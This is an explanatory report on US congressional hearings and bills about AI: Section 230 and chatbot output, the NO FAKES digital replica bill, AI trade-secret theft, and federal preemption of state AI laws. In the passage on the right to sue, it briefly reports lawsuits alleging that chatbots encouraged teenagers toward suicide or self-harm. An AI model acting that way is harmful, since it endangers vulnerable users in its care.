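A platform sued over a user's post normally relies on Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for content that others provide. The provision does not protect a company from liability for content it creates or helps develop, and it does not settle whether a chatbot's answer counts as the company's own content.

If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, the company could argue that the model only recombined what others had written, at a user's request, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. But neither the user nor any outside author wrote the false statement, so it seems more natural to say the company's system created it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, and he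 gave AI-generated poetry as an example of content that Section 230 would not protect. The court decided the case without ruling on whether Section 230 protects such content, a question that also matters for negligence and product liability suits over chatbots.

Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, but courts disagree about whether that exception includes state rights of publicity, so a victim's chances against a platform may depend on where she sues. The federal appeals court that covers California has limited the exception to federal law. The one that covers Pennsylvania has allowed a television newscaster to sue Facebook under state law over an advertisement that used her photograph.

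The NO FAKES Act would avoid this dispute because its text classifies it as "a law pertaining to intellectual property" for the purposes of Section 230. Platforms could not use Section 230 to defeat a claim under the Act, though they could still avoid liability by following its rules on notices. This would not help someone suing over a chatbot's false statement, which would be a different kind of claim.

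At the Los Angeles hearing, members of both parties were impatient with the platforms. Gaetz thought it unfair that they could make money from deepfakes without being liable for them. Adam Schiff asked whether they had deliberately avoided developing technology to remove fakes faster. Rothman blamed Section 230 for weakening their incentive to do so. Mohr thought current law was adequate, while Mason thought liability should extend to people who misuse the technology and to those who distribute or host the results.

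### The Senate vote and the objections

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, 2026. The vote was unanimous, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, but it was a voice vote, so individual votes weren't recorded. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that Democrat Alex Padilla and Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised concerns, mostly about free speech. They thought they could resolve these concerns before the full Senate votes, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

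NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would push platforms to remove lawful material. The damages support that argument, because a platform could owe up to $750,000 for wrongly leaving a song up but would owe nothing under the bill for wrongly taking one down. The bill does penalize people who knowingly send false notices, at $25,000 or more each, and it limits a platform's liability if the platform reasonably believed that the material was not a replica. But that limit does not clearly cover a platform that recognizes a replica and reasonably, but wrongly, thinks it is a parody, so removing the material would still be the cautious choice.

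The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill outright, arguing that it would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms (Trendacosta, *Tell Congress*, 2026). Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who leads the Senate effort, called the bill a "real compromise" after long talks with the groups it would affect. Supporters can point to its exceptions for news and parody and its process for contesting removals. YouTube and TikTok support it, which suggests that at least some large platforms think they can manage the burden.

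Critics also disagree with the sponsors about monitoring. The bill's text rules out any general duty to look for replicas, so Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) overstates the requirement in saying that platforms would have to monitor all AI-generated likenesses. The exception is that once someone has reported a replica, platforms built around user uploads would also have to remove later copies that match its digital fingerprint, a code that identifies one particular file or recording. This would mean checking new uploads against a list of reported replicas. Because the match must be nearly certain, the check should catch few innocent videos, but it might miss a fake that someone has edited slightly.

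### The June 2026 hearing and the House bill

The subcommittee returned to digital replicas at its hearing on June 30, twelve days after the Senate committee's vote. The House Judiciary Committee Republicans' notice lists five witnesses: Mohr; Sean Astin, the actor who leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA; Chris Floyd of the film company Amblin Entertainment; Steve Francis of IP House, which investigates piracy and counterfeiting; and Bhamati Viswanathan, a copyright scholar.

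Astin made the main case for regulating replicas, which he called "a disruption of human trust and connection". He also objected to companies using performers' work or likenesses unless the performers opt out, because he did not consider a failure to opt out to be consent. Viswanathan supported protection against replicas too. Mohr's association had taken no position on the NO FAKES Act in 2024. According to the Copyright Alliance, it now supported narrow legislation on replicas with strong safeguards, though Legis1 reported that the association still had reservations about parts of the bill.

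According to the Copyright Alliance, Issa told the witnesses that he expected no further hearing before the replica and piracy bills moved, and that the two sides were close to final compromises. The Alliance lobbies for copyright owners and had reason to sound optimistic. It also reported that Issa wanted the piracy bill to move "under his watch", but did not report that he set the same deadline for the replica bill.

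In *Ranking Member Raskin’s Opening Statement at Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Creators*, Raskin (2026) said it was long past time to address deepfakes and AI training. He did not commit to the NO FAKES Act. He wanted states to remain free to try different approaches, and he opposed taking away people's right to sue under common law, which he called "the basic national safety net for fairness". His position matters more now that he is seeking to chair the full committee.

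The bill also had support outside Congress. In a statement published by Representative Maria Salazar's office, Mitch Glazier, the head of the Recording Industry Association of America, said the White House's AI framework had recommended such legislation. Roll Call reported that Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the bill's leading sponsors, was negotiating with the White House to include it in a larger package that would preempt some state AI laws. That could give the bill another route to passage but would also tie it to a much more divisive subject.

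In late August, BillTrack50 (2026) still listed no action on the House bill after its referral to the Judiciary Committee on May 20. Its page for the Senate bill showed that bill waiting for a full Senate vote. There was no sign of a vote in either chamber by early December, about a month before both bills are due to expire.

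## Should federal law override state AI laws?

Leading members of both parties on the subcommittee say they would accept a national AI law. They disagree about how many state laws it should override, and whether Congress should override those laws before writing a replacement. Issa wants a single national standard, mainly because he thinks conflicting state rules would slow American companies and help China catch up. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that broadly overrides state AI laws.

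### China and stolen trade secrets

The subcommittee discussed the competition with China on May 7, 2025, at a hearing on trade secrets, which are valuable information that a company keeps confidential. AI developers depend on trade secrets because patents do not cover much of what they make, such as long files of source code. Issa said that China had invested at most a third as much in AI as the United States but had nearly caught up, partly through theft.

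Witnesses described several kinds of theft in the House Judiciary Committee's transcript *Protecting Our Edge* (2025). Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said Chinese firms had copied American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Mohr, the software industry's representative, said China also used insiders and cyberattacks, and made some companies reveal their technology in return for access to its market. He worried that foreign governments could finance patent lawsuits in the United States to obtain a company's secrets.

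Nicholas Andersen, a former cybersecurity official at the Department of Energy, blamed weak defenses at home. He said the government set no minimum security standards for companies building advanced models. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether the biggest risk was that a rival would hire a company's employees. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later said this was one of the main ways secrets leaked.

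The witnesses suggested different remedies:

- Jensen wanted intellectual property law to cover distillation. He also wanted the government to declassify intelligence for use in court, and to consider sabotaging the worst offenders.
- Mohr wanted more cybersecurity help for small companies and a strong federal review of foreign investment in American ones.
- Andersen wanted the government to treat AI companies as critical infrastructure and to screen American investments abroad that might expose sensitive technology.
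- Toner wanted more voluntary security testing and sharing of threat intelligence between developers and the government. She also suggested protecting companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate on security.

Jensen and Toner disagreed about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had alarmed American experts that January. Jensen called its methods "straight-up stealing". Toner replied that many American developers also use distillation, that its legality is unclear, and that DeepSeek's engineers had made real innovations too. Jensen thought export controls on advanced chips had been futile, but Toner thought they were working, because DeepSeek's chief executive had named access to computing power as his biggest constraint.

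Speakers at the hearing also disagreed about transparency. Issa opposed making companies disclose trade secrets or proprietary datasets. John Villasenor, a professor at UCLA, warned that if developers had to tell the government how they protected their models, hackers could steal that information and use it as a list of targets. Toner thought the conflict was mostly avoidable. She said companies need to keep their models and algorithms secret, while the public mainly needs to know about safety tests and how companies manage risks. Developers could show anything more sensitive to the government or independent auditors in private.

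Johnson asked her whether the need to beat China ruled out regulation. She said it did not, because good rules can make customers trust a product, and China regulates its own AI companies heavily. Her answer is persuasive, but it does not show that fifty different sets of rules would be harmless. The hearing made a better case for protecting AI companies from spies than for overriding state laws, since none of the thefts the witnesses described depended on a state law.

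### The case for a national standard

Later that month, the House passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1, after 17 Republican governors and many other state officials had objected.

Issa returned to the subject on September 18, 2025, with a hearing subtitled "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" In the transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he said that state legislatures were considering about a thousand AI bills, which would create a "patchwork" of conflicting rules. He argued that companies would put less effort into developing a product if they did not know whether they could release it nationwide. He wanted Congress to regulate AI as lightly as it had regulated the internet in the 1990s, and complained that California was starting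 to rival the European Union as a regulator. But the number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on companies, because many will never become law.

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, proposed that the federal government regulate how companies develop AI and that states regulate how people use it. A state could set rules for AI in its own schools or hospitals without affecting other states. But developers do not train a separate model for each state, so a California rule about training would effectively apply in Texas too.

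He contrasted this with *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Farmers can build different pens for pork sold in California, he said, but training a second frontier model would be a billion-dollar undertaking. That is a good practical reason for Congress to act, but it is less convincing as proof that the Constitution already forbids such state laws, because California won the pork case even though most of the affected farmers were in other states.

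Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said Congress could try another moratorium or override specific kinds of state law. If it chose the second course, he wanted it to:

1. override state regulation of frontier models first;
2. override state requirements for AI audits and for assessments of whether algorithms discriminate;
3. have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a working group on the remaining conflicts between federal and state policy.

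States would keep their general laws on fraud, discrimination, competition and consumer protection. Thierer pointed out that some Democratic governors, including Jared Polis of Colorado, were also worried about a patchwork of state laws, and that Polis had endorsed a moratorium.

David Bray of the Stimson Center, a think tank, preferred updating existing laws for each field, such as the federal rules on medical privacy. He argued that the risks differ too much for one sweeping AI law, because a system that recognizes images behaves more predictably than one that generates text. Zoe Lofgren agreed but thought states would still need room for their own laws.

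### The case for leaving states alone

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, called broad preemption "reckless" in the legal sense of disregarding an obvious risk. He argued that AI would certainly cause some harm but nobody could predict exactly what, so states needed the freedom to respond. He said states had already done this for the internet by passing laws on privacy policies and data breaches while Congress did little. In his view, those laws helped technology companies by making people willing to type their credit card numbers into a website.

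Ted Lieu, who had co-chaired the House AI task force, pressed Richards on how a company would cope if one state required no testing of a model, another required tests in 27 areas and a third in 35. Richards admitted that this would be "very challenging" and said he would welcome a reasonable federal statute that overrode some state laws. He and Thierer were therefore closer than their opening statements suggested. They mainly disagreed about what Congress should do before it had agreed on federal rules.

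Raskin focused on the period before Congress passes a national law. He said Congress left state laws on clean air and the minimum wage in place before it passed national ones. A moratorium would block state AI laws without replacing them. Richards could not think of a precedent for this. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Thierer had praised, is a partial one. It stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access without creating a federal tax, but it covered far less than a moratorium on AI laws would.

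Lofgren made much the same objection as Raskin. Issa, the chair, had opened the hearing by attacking state regulation, but he agreed with her and said that preemption "without a solution" would "not be well received". The hearing took place less than three months after the Senate vote.

Kevin Kiley, a former California legislator, was scornful of his old colleagues' ability to regulate AI. He wanted the federal government to restrain them and also to give more support to research on safety and alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, because companies may not have enough incentive to do this research themselves. He thought states should concentrate on preparing for AI in areas such as schools and transportation.

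### The right to sue

Johnson's main concern was common law, the law that judges develop by deciding cases. It includes negligence, which lets people sue someone whose lack of reasonable care injured them, even if no legislature has passed an AI law.

Johnson relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about a heart catheter that burst during surgery. A federal statute barred states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices. The court held that this word covered common law duties as well as state statutes, so the patient could not sue the manufacturer for negligence. He concluded that a law preempting state AI laws would also end common law claims unless it explicitly protected them.

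Frazier told Issa nearly the opposite, that common law survives unless Congress very clearly overrides it. The answer depends on the statute's wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a common law suit over a boat engine even though a federal statute overrode any conflicting state "law or regulation". Johnson's rule is too broad, but his advice is sound because one explicit sentence in a bill could prevent years of litigation.

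Several parents in the audience had a direct interest in whether federal law would override state AI laws. Megan Garcia was suing Character Technologies and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. Kristin Bride and Juliana Arnold had each lost a teenager too. Arnold's daughter died after buying a counterfeit pill online. A Texas mother attended as Jane Doe, and Raskin said chatbots had encouraged her son to harm himself.

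Issa ended the hearing by telling the families that any new law should "in no way" stop lawsuits they could already bring. He also asked Richards whether protecting common law would be enough to let states look after their citizens. Richards said states should also be able to experiment with new laws, and Issa said he fully agreed. That is hard to reconcile with his complaints about a patchwork of state laws, unless he meant laws on how people use AI.

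Issa also put in the record his own bill from the previous Congress, H.R. 10550, the *Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). It would have amended trademark law so that if a business used a digital replica of a living person in connection with its products, courts would presume the replica misled customers. The bill would not have preempted state law generally, but anyone who relied on that presumption would have given up most other claims over the same replica, including claims under state law.

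### From an executive order to a bipartisan draft

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block state AI laws, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" the same month, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026).

On December 11, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on whether the lawsuits succeed and whether states need the money.

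In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that recommended a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the commission had no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

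In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the Act, but no court had ruled. The administration may therefore be able to discourage state regulation without winning a case or persuading Congress to pass a law.

The most detailed attempt at a compromise came from outside the subcommittee. On June 4, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. States could still regulate the use of AI but not how developers build it, Broadband Breakfast (2026) reported. This restriction would last three years. The draft would also require frontier developers to publish safety information, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

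The draft answered Raskin's objection that preemption would leave a vacuum, but it did not satisfy every safety group. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said in a statement quoted by Roll Call (2026) that the bill would turn a floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. LawAI, a legal research institute, wanted legislation as soon as possible, because the government had apparently had to use powers not designed for frontier AI to improvise a response to one company.

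### Which state laws would survive?

Here are three ways California might hold an AI company to account. The first is SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed eleven days after the September 2025 hearing. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Frazier had called it the "least bad" state bill on AI development that he had seen, though he wanted Congress to set such rules instead. The second is a law that requires companion chatbots to tell users they are not human and to respond safely to talk of suicide. The third is a parent suing for negligence after a chatbot harms their child.

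| | Full moratorium | Thierer's plan | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Blocked | Blocked | Probably blocked for three years |
| Chatbot law | Blocked | Unclear | Probably survives |
| Negligence suit | Depends on the wording | Survives | Probably survives |

SB 53 fares worst because it regulates the developers of frontier models, which both Thierer and the draft's sponsors wanted to put under federal control. The draft would give Californians similar federal protections in return, while a moratorium would give them none.

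The chatbot law is harder to classify. Thierer did not list such laws among those to override, but he preferred states to rely on general laws. The draft would probably leave it in place as a rule about use. But a company could argue that the law regulates development, because the company has to retrain its model to make the chatbot respond safely. Frazier's distinction between development and use is clear for an audit of a model before release, but much less clear for the behavior of a finished product.

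The parent's suit raises a similar problem. Negligence is a general law, and Thierer said that general laws would be exempt under a moratorium too. But if the parent claims that the company trained its model carelessly, a court would have to judge how the company built it. Only a clear exception for common law would remove the doubt about whether the suit is exempt.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements would increase with a developer's size and include independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

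The bill's preemption clause is narrower than a moratorium. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, protections for minors, and rules for the businesses and people who use AI. The negligence suit and a chatbot law that protects children would therefore be more likely to survive than SB 53, although California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new.

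Trahan proposed a different approach, "floor preemption", on November 19. Federal law would override state laws that protect people less than it does, but leave more protective ones in place. This would meet Carson's objection but give up much of the uniformity that Issa and the technology companies want. A developer would still have to follow California's rules wherever they were stricter, and someone would have to decide which of two different safety rules is more protective.

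None of this has become law. In September 2025, Issa said his hearing was "perhaps" the last before members marked up several AI bills. Nine months later, he was still describing the digital replica and piracy bills as close to advancing. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.
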